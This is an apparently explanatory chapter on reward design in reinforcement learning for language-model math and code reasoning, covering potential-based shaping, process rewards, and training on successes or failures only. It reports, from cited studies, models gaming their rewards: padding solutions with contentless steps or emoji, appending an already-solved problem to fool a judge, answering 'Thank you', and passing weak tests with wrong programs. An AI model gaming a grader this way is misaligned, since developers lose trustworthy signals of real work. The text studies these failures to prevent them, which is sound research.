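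In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a smaller version with four places in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each step between places subtracts 1 point and the final step to the goal earns 100, so a direct ride from the far end earns 100 − 3 = 97.

If each step between places towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back still loses 1. The direct ride earns 106, and each time the rider goes forward and back adds 1 point. A rider who does this 1,000 times before finishing earns 1,106, and without a time limit the rider can always earn more by doing it again.

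The same thing happens whenever the bonuses around a loop add up to more than the points lost going round it. The learner ends up where it started with a net gain, and can repeat the loop until it has earned more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. A smaller bonus, such as 1.5, would have been safe here because going forward and back loses 2 points in total.

### Charging for the way back

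Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in every task. Adding such bonuses to guide learning is called reward shaping. Their method gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close s is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. By the theorem, a policy is best with this bonus if and only if it is best without it.

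To see why, add up the bonuses over a ride of T steps, discounting each one for its delay. Every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If the potential at the end of the task is zero, the total bonus is −Φ(start) for every route, so it can't change which route is best.

Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four places, and 9 to the goal. (Without discounting, only the differences matter, so we can subtract 9 from all of them to make the goal's potential zero.) A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore earns no bonus and loses the usual 2 points, while every ride from the far end to the goal earns exactly 9 extra, however many detours it includes.

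With discounting, the penalty for a step back still cancels the reward for the step forward. If γ = 0.9 and the potentials are 0 and 3, the step forward gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the step back gets −3. The penalty comes one step later, so its value at the start is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7.

So a bonus of this kind can't be reward-only if the learner can go back. Without discounting, the bonuses around a loop have to add up to zero, so if one step earns a reward, another has to carry a penalty. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, can make a worse policy look best in some task. A developer can safely use one only by knowing more about the task, as we did when we compared the bonus of 1.5 with what the learner loses by riding.

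A written solution can't loop, because each step makes the text longer, but a model can add filler steps that earn a bonus without helping to solve the problem. The theorem still applies if we treat the text so far as the situation, but it is too strict for a developer who wants to discourage guessing. Every complete solution to a problem would get the same total bonus, so a correct guess would still earn the same reward as a sound attempt. The bonus could only help the model learn faster. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, in several algorithms, a potential-based bonus leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates of each action's value.

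A developer who wants to reward sound reasoning more than guessing therefore has to break the rule on purpose, and then make sure the model can't get the bonus by doing something easier.

### A solution worth 146 points

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of rewarding steps without penalties. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step earned up to 1 point from a process reward model, a second network that scores each step.

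The model learned to write many short steps with no content. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence that starts 1, 3, 9, 15, it wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored 0.96 and 0.93. Towards the end, its steps were single words or emoji. Even "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The whole solution scored 146.42 points, as much as 29 right answers would.

The way Gao and colleagues labelled the process reward model's training data probably contributed to this. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. An empty step after a good start passes this test easily, because it doesn't prevent later steps from reaching the right answer.

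### Why a constant matters here

In the earlier examples, adding the same number to every reward changed nothing because the baseline rose by the same amount. This holds when each attempt receives the number once. If every step receives a constant c, a solution with n steps gains n × c, so the amount added depends on how many steps the model writes.

Suppose one grader gives 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, while another gives 0 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. Their scores differ by 1 at every step. The table shows how both graders score attempts at the cubic problem that all give the right answer, 5. The padded guess is the ordinary guess plus 20 true but useless steps. The last two columns combine the first grader's scores in other ways.

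| Attempt | Good and bad steps | Credits only, added up | Deductions only, added up | Average credit | Lowest credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12 and 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess | 4 and 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Padded guess | 24 and 2 | 24 | −2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Answer alone | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | no score | no score |

The padded guess earns twice as much as the sound attempt if we add up credits. Adding up deductions instead means padding earns nothing, but an answer without any reasoning then scores the same as a full solution. On average it scores higher, because a model that tries the algebra will sometimes make mistakes and lose points.

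A bonus and a deduction were interchangeable under GRPO when each attempt had a single score, but not when the developer adds up scores for individual steps, because credits encourage the model to write more steps and deductions encourage it to write fewer. The simplest fix is to give one bonus for the whole attempt, like the 0.5 for sound reasoning in the earlier examples, or to cap the total of the step scores.

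### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the total. If sₖ is the score of step k, their Clip rule gives the step

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, "Establish formula" would earn 0 instead of 0.96, and "Step nothing" would earn −0.77 instead of 0.13. No step can earn more than zero, so padding never pays. Clip is therefore a pure penalty scheme, the exact opposite of a reward-only one.

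Delta pays each step the difference between its score and the next one's. In a solution with K steps,

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for every step before K − 1

rₖ = sₖ for step K − 1

rₖ = 0 for the last step, which the reward for the answer covers

Five steps that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93 would earn 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. The total is 0.98, the score of the first step, and it would still be 0.98 if the solution had 50 more steps. The differences cancel much as they do with potentials, but the total still depends on the first step the model writes. The update for step k counts only rewards from that step onwards, which add up to sₖ plus the reward for the answer. Each step therefore gets credit for its own quality, regardless of how many steps follow.

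The table shows how often the model solved competition problems from the MATH dataset when it always chose the most likely next token.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9% |
| Answer only | 30.6% |
| Answer and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

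With the raw scores, accuracy fell to less than half its level before training, and it fell further in later passes. Clip and Delta reversed this loss, but accuracy with both was less than one point higher than with rewarding the answer alone. For the larger Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, accuracy with both was slightly lower than with rewarding the answer alone (76.0% against 76.4%).

Gao and colleagues also tried more obvious remedies on solutions they had padded themselves. Subtracting a fixed amount from each step's reward could still leave the padded solution with the higher total, because the deduction works only if it exceeds the reward for a filler step. After a deduction of 0.1, "Step nothing" would still earn a small positive reward, and a repeated good step would earn a large one. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

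*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports two reward schemes in which dividing by the number of steps went wrong during training. One led the model to write more steps, and the other led it to write fewer. In the first, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that a judge model marked correct. Splitting good steps into smaller ones raises that share. If we split each of the guess's four good steps into three, 12 of its 14 steps are good, and its share rises from 0.67 to 0.86 with the same two errors. The model did something similar, taking 19 steps on a problem early in training and 39 on the same problem later. In the second scheme, each step earned +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into a single step to get the full point.

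When the format of the answer was unrestricted, the model used a third trick, unrelated to counting. It attempted the problem and then appended a different one that it had already solved. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

### Only the worst step counts

The last column of the table on the cubic problem can't be raised by padding, since adding good steps never improves the worst one. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a method called PURE on this idea. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the reward that counts towards step t is

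G = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t is no later than w

G = 0 if t is later than w

All the steps up to the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and the steps after it get nothing. In practice PURE approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last one gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with the usual sum on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that described how to approach a problem and low scores to faulty calculations, so the model learned to describe an approach and never carry it out. By training step 80, its average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%.

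With the worst step, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The best version did about as well as a model trained only on whether its answers were right, although its own training never checked an answer. (Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3% and 48.3%, but the five scores behind the 49.3% average 48.3% too.)

But the minimum only delayed the problem. From about training step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a friendly opening line can't depend on whether a solution follows. The minimum probably makes this worse, because a one-step answer has no later step that could lower its score.

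The baseline caused another failure. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions at every step. This is the constant from the previous example with a minus sign, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model ended up writing one enormous step. The researchers fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens, with the same fixed maximum length for every solution.

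Checking the final answers of 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept the training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, mostly because accuracy on one test rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. This protection failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards on a related model. The model happened to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

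### Credit up to the first mistake

Two methods from 2026 use the judge only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution, then favor the text before it over the text after it. People agree more easily on where a solution first goes wrong than on whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.8, so this use of the judge is also easier to test.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of wrong solutions in their training began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps. They also gave a model 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. On eight problems where every attempt failed, the model reached the right answer from at least one correct beginning when it continued from each one 32 times. Continuing from many beginnings gave the model far more attempts than it had the first time, which makes this result less impressive.

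Their method, VPPO, gives a reward of 1 to every token in a correct solution, α to every token before the first mistake in a wrong solution, and 0 to all other tokens. They set α to 0.5 and subtract the group's average from the rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation.

In the earlier group of ten attempts at the cubic problem, seven had the right answer. If the first third of each of the other three is correct, the average is (7 + 3 × 0.5/3)/10 = 0.75. The correct part of a wrong attempt then gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the rest gets −0.75. On a problem where all ten attempts fail, the average is only about 0.17, so the correct beginnings get +0.33 and the rest −0.17. An outcome reward would teach the model nothing from such a group. (For stronger models, Liu and colleagues replace a negative value for the correct part with zero.)

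The first version of VPPO led to padding. By splitting a large faulty step into many small ones, the model could put more text before the first mistake and earn α for it. Liu and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the last stretch before the mistake, where this extra text mostly appears. They made the unrewarded stretch as long, in tokens, as the problem statement, which substantially reduced the number of steps. They admit that this length happened to work best and probably won't suit every case.

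With this fix, average accuracy over eight sets of problems was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with GRPO in all three models. For example, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 38.0% instead of 36.6%.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, use an ordinary language model as the judge. It first solves the problem itself, and they use its judgement only if its own answer is right. They start from the usual GRPO advantages, A(correct) and A(incorrect), and assign

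A(correct) − b to every token in a correct solution

λ × A(correct) − b to tokens before the first mistake

A(incorrect) − b to tokens from the mistake onwards

where b makes the average over all tokens zero. With λ = 1, a token before the mistake gets as much as one in a correct solution. With λ = 0, it gets only −b, which is usually slightly negative.

Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out padding. First, a correct solution must always earn more in total than a wrong one, however long the wrong one is. This holds if λ is smaller than the average length of correct solutions divided by the maximum length, which was about 0.3 in their training. Second, a wrong solution must not gain from a longer correct part, so λ × A(correct) can't exceed b. Since b was only about 0.05, λ can barely exceed 0. They also treat any solution that hits the length limit as wrong from its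 first token. Otherwise a model could avoid mistakes by writing correct but pointless steps until it ran out of space.

They tested three values of λ on Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Average accuracy in mathematics | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

The largest bonus produced the longest solutions and the smallest improvement, as the conditions predict. But λ = 0.5 violates both conditions and did not make solutions longer than λ = 0 did, so the conditions may be stricter than necessary. The best result came from giving the correct part of a solution no reward but sparing it most of the penalty for the mistake that followed. Most of the improvement seems to come from treating the two parts differently, because using the same judge just to mark whole solutions right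 or wrong reached only 62.4%.

Neither method does much to discourage a guess that happens to be right. VPPO looks for mistakes only in solutions with wrong answers, so in the group of ten, a correct guess still gets +0.25 on every token, compared with +0.3 under a plain outcome reward. Cliff's judge sometimes rejected flawed reasoning behind a right answer, but its instructions for mathematics describe a solution with a matching answer as almost always correct. Both methods mainly help the model keep good beginnings that an outcome reward would punish. This could still weaken guessing indirectly, if the model gets better at finishing the sound solutions it starts.

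## Training on successes only, or on failures only

Several research groups have removed either the rewards or the penalties from training to study the effect of the other alone. They sort rollouts by final answer, so a correct guess counts as a success even if its reasoning is bad. Their experiments therefore test the effect of penalizing wrong answers, but not of penalizing flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

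Many guesses are wrong, though, and these do count as failures. Removing the penalties can therefore still change how often a model guesses.

### Two halves with the same average

In Zhu and colleagues' formulas, positive-only training raises the total probability of correct answers, and negative-only training lowers the total probability of wrong ones. These probabilities add up to one, so the two methods make the same change on average. The table shows this for the three attempts at the cubic, with logit changes in the order guess, sound, wrong.

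| Sampled attempt | Probability | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | +0.50, −0.20, −0.30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sound | 0.2 | −0.50, +0.80, −0.30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.50, +0.20, −0.70 |
| Weighted average | | +0.15, +0.06, −0.21 | +0.15, +0.06, −0.21 |

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, positive-only training amounts to using a baseline of 0, and negative-only training to using a baseline of 1. Neither uses the group average, because Zhu and colleagues switched off the usual normalization. The rewards within each half are all equal, so normalizing would have cancelled them. Chung and colleagues found that a low baseline makes a policy repeat what it has already done, while a high one leaves it more likely to try alternatives. We should expect the same difference between positive-only and negative-only training.

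The individual rows show how it arises. In positive-only training, a sampled guess makes the sound attempt less likely, even though both are correct. In negative-only training, a sampled failure makes both more likely, but it raises the guess's logit by 0.5 and the sound attempt's by only 0.2, because the increases are proportional to the current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it preserves the model's existing tendencies, but it also preserves a tendency to guess if the model has one.

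Once every answer is correct, negative-only training stops changing the model. Positive-only training keeps reinforcing whatever the model samples, so the mix of lucky guesses and sound reasoning drifts at random. In linear reward-inaction, an older algorithm that Williams discusses, a habit that makes up 70% of the behaviour at this point has a 70% chance of eventually replacing the other entirely.

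Zhu and colleagues apply the same analysis to single tokens. If a wrong solution contains a token that had a probability of 0.99, the penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01, before multiplying by the learning rate. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 falls by 0.7. (The printed formulas also multiply by the token's probability, but the confident token's logit still falls far less.) Penalties therefore do little damage to basic grammar, where the model is nearly certain. Directly rewarding varied output, by contrast, pushes down confident tokens even when the confidence is justified.

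In real training, the averages are only approximately equal, because training often divides by response length and makes several updates from one batch. Eight rollouts are also a small sample of the ways to solve a problem, so the differences between the rows can matter a lot.

### One attempt or 256

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. They compared each half with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that uses a critic. They then gave the first model 256 attempts at each test problem. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@k is

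pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include at least one correct one. The table gives the results in percent for 1, 8 and 256 attempts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2, 88.4, 96.9 | 6.1, 17.9, 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1, 84.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 18.6, 43.3 |
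| Negative-only | 75.7, 90.1, 96.9 | 10.0, 24.1, 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3, 88.4, 95.5 | 10.3, 24.0, 50.0 |

Positive-only training beat the untrained model when each had one attempt, but did worse when they had many. Zhu and colleagues say it fell behind at more than 8 attempts, though in their detailed results this happened at 4 attempts on MATH, 8 on AMC23 (another set of competition problems) and 16 on AIME 2025. Negative-only training matched or beat the untrained model at every number of attempts on all three sets.

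A model can improve this much without ever being rewarded for a right answer. This is a little surprising, but less so given the equal averages, since lowering the probability of wrong answers necessarily raises the probability of right ones.

The AIME figures are less reliable than they look. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap between positive-only training and no training at 256 attempts is a single problem. Zhu and colleagues also checked only the answers, and random guessing would solve about 23% of AIME problems in 256 attempts. Some of the advantage of negative-only training at high k may therefore come from more varied guesses. The 5.7-point loss on MATH after positive-only training is more convincing, because MATH has far more problems.

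The second model, Qwen3-4B, provides better evidence about habits. It has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. It solved 94.0% of MATH problems at the first attempt after negative-only training and 93.9% after GRPO, nearly the same as the 94.5% it had solved before training with thinking on. Positive-only training brought no improvement and considerably lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Rewarding the model's successes only strengthened the way it was already solving these problems, even though it was capable of a better one.

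With negative-only training, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by adding back a little positive reinforcement, giving 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, these rewards correspond to a baseline of about 0.91. The model scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256, keeping nearly all the benefit of both positive-only and negative-only training.

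### The model that learned to guess

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and got less encouraging results. They used DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, to train on both successes and failures.

| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both halves | Improved, but less than with both halves |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess answers | Drifted into garbled text |
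| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

The first model is one of the two that Zhu and colleagues used. It had seen a lot of reasoning during its initial training, which may be why it could improve from successes alone or failures alone. Even with this model, negative-only training equalled DAPO only when the model had 32 attempts.

When Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model that hadn't been fine-tuned, was trained only on successes, its reward first fell sharply and then recovered. Meanwhile, its responses grew shorter until it gave only a final answer with no working, a habit that reward-only training is supposed to replace. It also got worse at most of the AIME problems that Tang and colleagues used for validation. One possible reason is that it had memorized answers to the training problems, which would raise the reward without helping on new ones.

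Tang and colleagues say that rewarding correct answers favours the most efficient path to them and so implicitly penalizes extra steps. The outcome reward alone can't explain this, because it is the same for long and short solutions. Token weighting might explain it, since the formula of Zhu and colleagues divides each response's reward by its length, which gives each token in a short correct answer more weight. Chance could also explain it, because positive-only training tends to keep reinforcing whatever happens to succeed early. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

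The same model improved when trained on both successes and failures. Penalties for wrong answers were apparently enough to prevent this habit, presumably because a bare guess at a competition problem usually fails. This fits the earlier argument that a flawed habit fades when it succeeds less often than the alternative. We can't infer from this what happens to guesses that usually succeed. Tang and colleagues also don't report how many correct answers had flawed reasoning under any of the three kinds of training.

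In the example with three attempts, probability taken from the wrong attempt could go only to the guess or the sound attempt. A real model can write anything, such as the garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties keep moving probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones. They also measured "discovery", the share of short word sequences that had never appeared in earlier rollouts. Negative-only training scored highest, but garbled text would also score well on this measure.

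Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of correct or wrong rollouts by factors between 0.2 and 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size, and giving correct rollouts half the weight of wrong ones worked best. They tested this only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their ratio isn't directly comparable with the 0.1 of Zhu and colleagues, because they applied their weights after subtracting the group average. If half the answers are correct, a ratio of 0.5 acts like a baseline of about 0.67, compared with 0.91 for Zhu and colleagues.

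Zhu and colleagues' weighting beat DAPO by only about one point on average in each of the three models. In *ResRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this weighting with GRPO on mathematics problems and found larger but inconsistent differences. The weighting scored 11.6 points higher with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1 point lower with a 4-billion one and 5.7 points higher with an 8-billion one.

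Tang and colleagues gained more, three to five points over DAPO, by giving extra weight early in training to unlikely tokens in correct solutions and likely tokens in wrong ones. This could help a rare but sound method catch up with a common guess, although it would help a rare kind of guess just as much.

### Imitating the correct solutions

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simple and common form of positive-only training. The model samples several solutions to each problem, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model learns to imitate the rest. The process then repeats with the updated model. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that this can be seen as a version of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

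In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared training on successes only with methods that also learn from failures. In each round they took 1,024 mathematics problems and sampled four solutions to each. They also tried an improved version of success-only training with two standard corrections. One reweights each solution to allow for changes in the model since the solution was sampled, and the other limits how far an update can change the model. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of problems.

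| Method | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection sampling | Successes | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Rejection sampling, improved | Successes | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE with +1 and −1 | Both | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The improved version came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, when its outputs had become much less varied, and GRPO overtook it. These scores are averages over single attempts, where positive-only training looks best. Xiong and colleagues don't report pass@k, so their small gap doesn't contradict the larger losses that Zhu and colleagues found with many attempts.

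REINFORCE did worse than the improved rejection sampling even though it had more information. Xiong and colleagues attribute this mainly to problems on which every rollout fails. Those rollouts all score −1, and with no baseline, the update pushes the model away from everything it tried without any success to move towards. Removing these problems raised the training reward a lot, while removing the problems the model always solved had little effect.

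Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's benefit comes mostly from ignoring such groups, where every advantage is zero. But subtracting the group average from the REINFORCE rewards also removes these groups' contribution, and they report that this alone didn't improve the reward, so something else in GRPO may matter too.

The failed groups may still be useful. In *Spectral Policy Optimization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave partial credit for the part of a wrong solution before its first mistake, much as VPPO does. They reported improvements over GRPO for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

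How well rejection sampling works depends on its filter. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that a model's own correct solutions were about twice as efficient for fine-tuning as solutions from more capable models. But adding more of them for the same problems could stop helping or even make the model worse. The researchers attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps in some correct solutions, which the model learns along with the rest.

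This is the closest these experiments come to flawed reasoning that succeeds. To remedy it, Setlur and colleagues used failures as well, but only after finding the step from which the model usually couldn't recover. They trained the model to prefer a correct solution over a wrong one cut off at this step. This gave the same benefit as eight times as much correct data. Contrasting whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones gave little improvement as the data grew.

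Under this method, a step is bad if the model can no longer reach the right answer after taking it. This test catches irrelevant steps that lead the model to a wrong answer on some problem, so training with it can undo some of what the model learned from correct answers with flawed reasoning. But it doesn't catch a guess that reliably gives the right answer.

A related method, STaR, can more directly teach a model to justify answers after the fact. When a problem is too hard, STaR shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) explains that the model sometimes can't produce this reasoning, so it writes something incorrect and copies the answer from the hint. The filter accepts this as a correct solution, and the model then learns from it.

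Discarding traces with wrong answers can also remove good reasoning. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), only 421 of 1,000 reasoning traces had correct answers, and the discarded traces were mostly long attempts at hard problems. *Hint Tuning* argues that these attempts taught useful habits, such as breaking down a problem and checking intermediate results. A developer who trains only on successes may therefore lose careful attempts that ended in a slip, while keeping lucky guesses.

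### When passing a check proves little

The case for learning only from failures is strongest when a failed check is reliable and a passed one isn't. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such checks. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, for example, but one that passes two or three may still have bugs. Similarly, a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

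Before training, Qwen3-4B produced wrong answers that passed the checks. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems with about two public tests each, 21% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong. On logic puzzles where the check covered only the format and the permitted values, 73% of the accepted answers were wrong. Ordinary training rewards all of these wrong answers.

Their method, NOPO, never rewards a response for passing. It lowers the probability of rejected responses and has two safeguards against the drift that Tang and colleagues saw. The first is a loss that weakens as it takes effect. For a rejected response y to a problem x,

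Δ = ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x)

loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + exp(βΔ))

where π is the current model, π₀ is the model before training and β is 0.1. The strength of the push is 2/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). It starts at 1, and it has fallen to about 0.24 by the time the logarithm of the response's probability has dropped by 20.

The second safeguard multiplies the loss by the share of the group's responses that passed, so passing responses affect training only through their number. If none passed, the group has no effect. In the earlier group of ten attempts at the cubic, seven passed, so each wrong attempt gets a weight of 0.7, which equals the size of its negative advantage in GRPO before dividing by the standard deviation. NOPO is therefore roughly the negative half of GRPO with the first safeguard added.

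Xu and colleagues judged the results with complete tests or known answers, which they did not use as rewards in training. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted as in Zhu and colleagues | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

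With one attempt, GRPO did far better than NOPO. NOPO barely improved on the untrained model, and did slightly worse than it on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. NOPO has an advantage only when the model makes many attempts, and the user then needs a way to recognise the correct one.

The models had also trained on the test problems, though without the complete tests, so results on new problems are more informative. After training on CodeContests, the NOPO model solved an average of 29.5% of the problems in three other programming sets within 16 attempts, compared with 23.7% for the untrained model and 23.3% for the GRPO model. Xu and colleagues also had to watch for the kind of instability that Tang and colleagues found. They stopped training at 150 updates and, if a model's output became too random, used a version saved before that happened.

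The result most relevant to bad habits is that the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO but rose with GRPO. Rewarding every pass seems to have taught the model some ways to pass without being correct. These became less common without that reward, even though NOPO never penalized a program for passing wrongly. However, the complete tests measure only whether a program works, so a lucky guess would still count as a success.

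*Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different task, training models to find the right place to click on a screen using labels that the training procedure had to guess. Learning only from supposed successes raised the reward quickly, but accuracy hardly improved and then slipped from 87.2% to 86.7%. Learning only from supposed failures was slower but ended up more accurate. Combining both helped further on this test, because it is relatively easy and the supposed successes were still fairly reliable.

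NOPO can work with a check that misses most failures. On the logic puzzles, the check caught only about a third of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers, and NOPO still did 5 points better than GRPO with 16 attempts. But NOPO gains little if the check catches very few failures. On a set of olympiad problems, Xu and colleagues had each model check its own solutions. At least 95% of the rejections were correct, but the models rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions. NOPO then scored less than a point above GRPO with the smaller model and slightly below it with the larger one. A developer who used such a judge to penalize flawed reasoning would leave most of it unpenalized.

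## Exploration, entropy collapse and fixed habits

Even a judge that catches every flaw can reward only the solutions the model writes. If a model guesses on nearly every attempt, a bonus for sound reasoning rarely applies, and training can make the few sound attempts rarer. Exploration means trying alternatives to find out how much reward they get. Researchers usually measure a model's entropy to track how much it can still explore.

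### Entropy and its collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over its options:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice. In the original cubic example, with probabilities of 0.5 for the guess, 0.2 for the sound attempt and 0.3 for the wrong one, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.32 + 0.36 = 1.03. If guessing rises to 0.98 and the other two fall to 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.11. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture, because it is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. In this example, it falls from 2.8 to 1.1.

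Researchers usually calculate a language model's entropy at each token and average it over the text. This average often falls close to zero during training, which they call entropy collapse. A rewarded output becomes more likely, so the model samples the alternatives less often, and they have fewer chances to be rewarded.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed this in 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, trained without any measure to preserve entropy. Over 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200. A simple formula fitted the relation between the two:

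R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the score on test problems, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of options per token, the score rises linearly as that number falls. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, for example, a model with an entropy of 0.5 scores 0.31. At zero entropy it scores 0.5, the highest score the formula allows with these constants. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict the scores over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about one percentage point.

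They don't think the formula is universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models and data. A good fit also doesn't show that lost entropy caused the plateau, since any two quantities that change fast and then level off tend to fit a smooth curve.

The direction of the change is easier to explain. For a small update with learning rate η, the change in entropy is approximately

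ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, p × A)

where A is the advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likelier options also tend to get the larger push. In the original cubic example this gives −0.029η, so entropy falls. A rare option with a high advantage has the opposite effect. A bonus for a rare sound method would therefore raise entropy at first, provided that the model samples the method at all.

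### One sound attempt in a hundred

Suppose the model guesses correctly in 79% of its attempts, gives a wrong answer in 20% and reasons soundly in 1%. The probability that a group of eight rollouts contains no sound attempt is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The bonus has no effect in those groups, whatever its size.

| Probability of a sound attempt | Groups of 8 with none | Groups of 64 with none |
|---|---|---|
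| 0.2 | 17% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |

Groups without a sound attempt still make sound attempts somewhat less likely. If a group has six correct guesses and two wrong answers, the update raises the guess's logit, lowers the wrong attempt's and leaves the sound attempt's unchanged. But guesses are far more common than wrong answers, so the guess gains more probability than the wrong attempt loses, and the sound attempt's probability falls by the difference.

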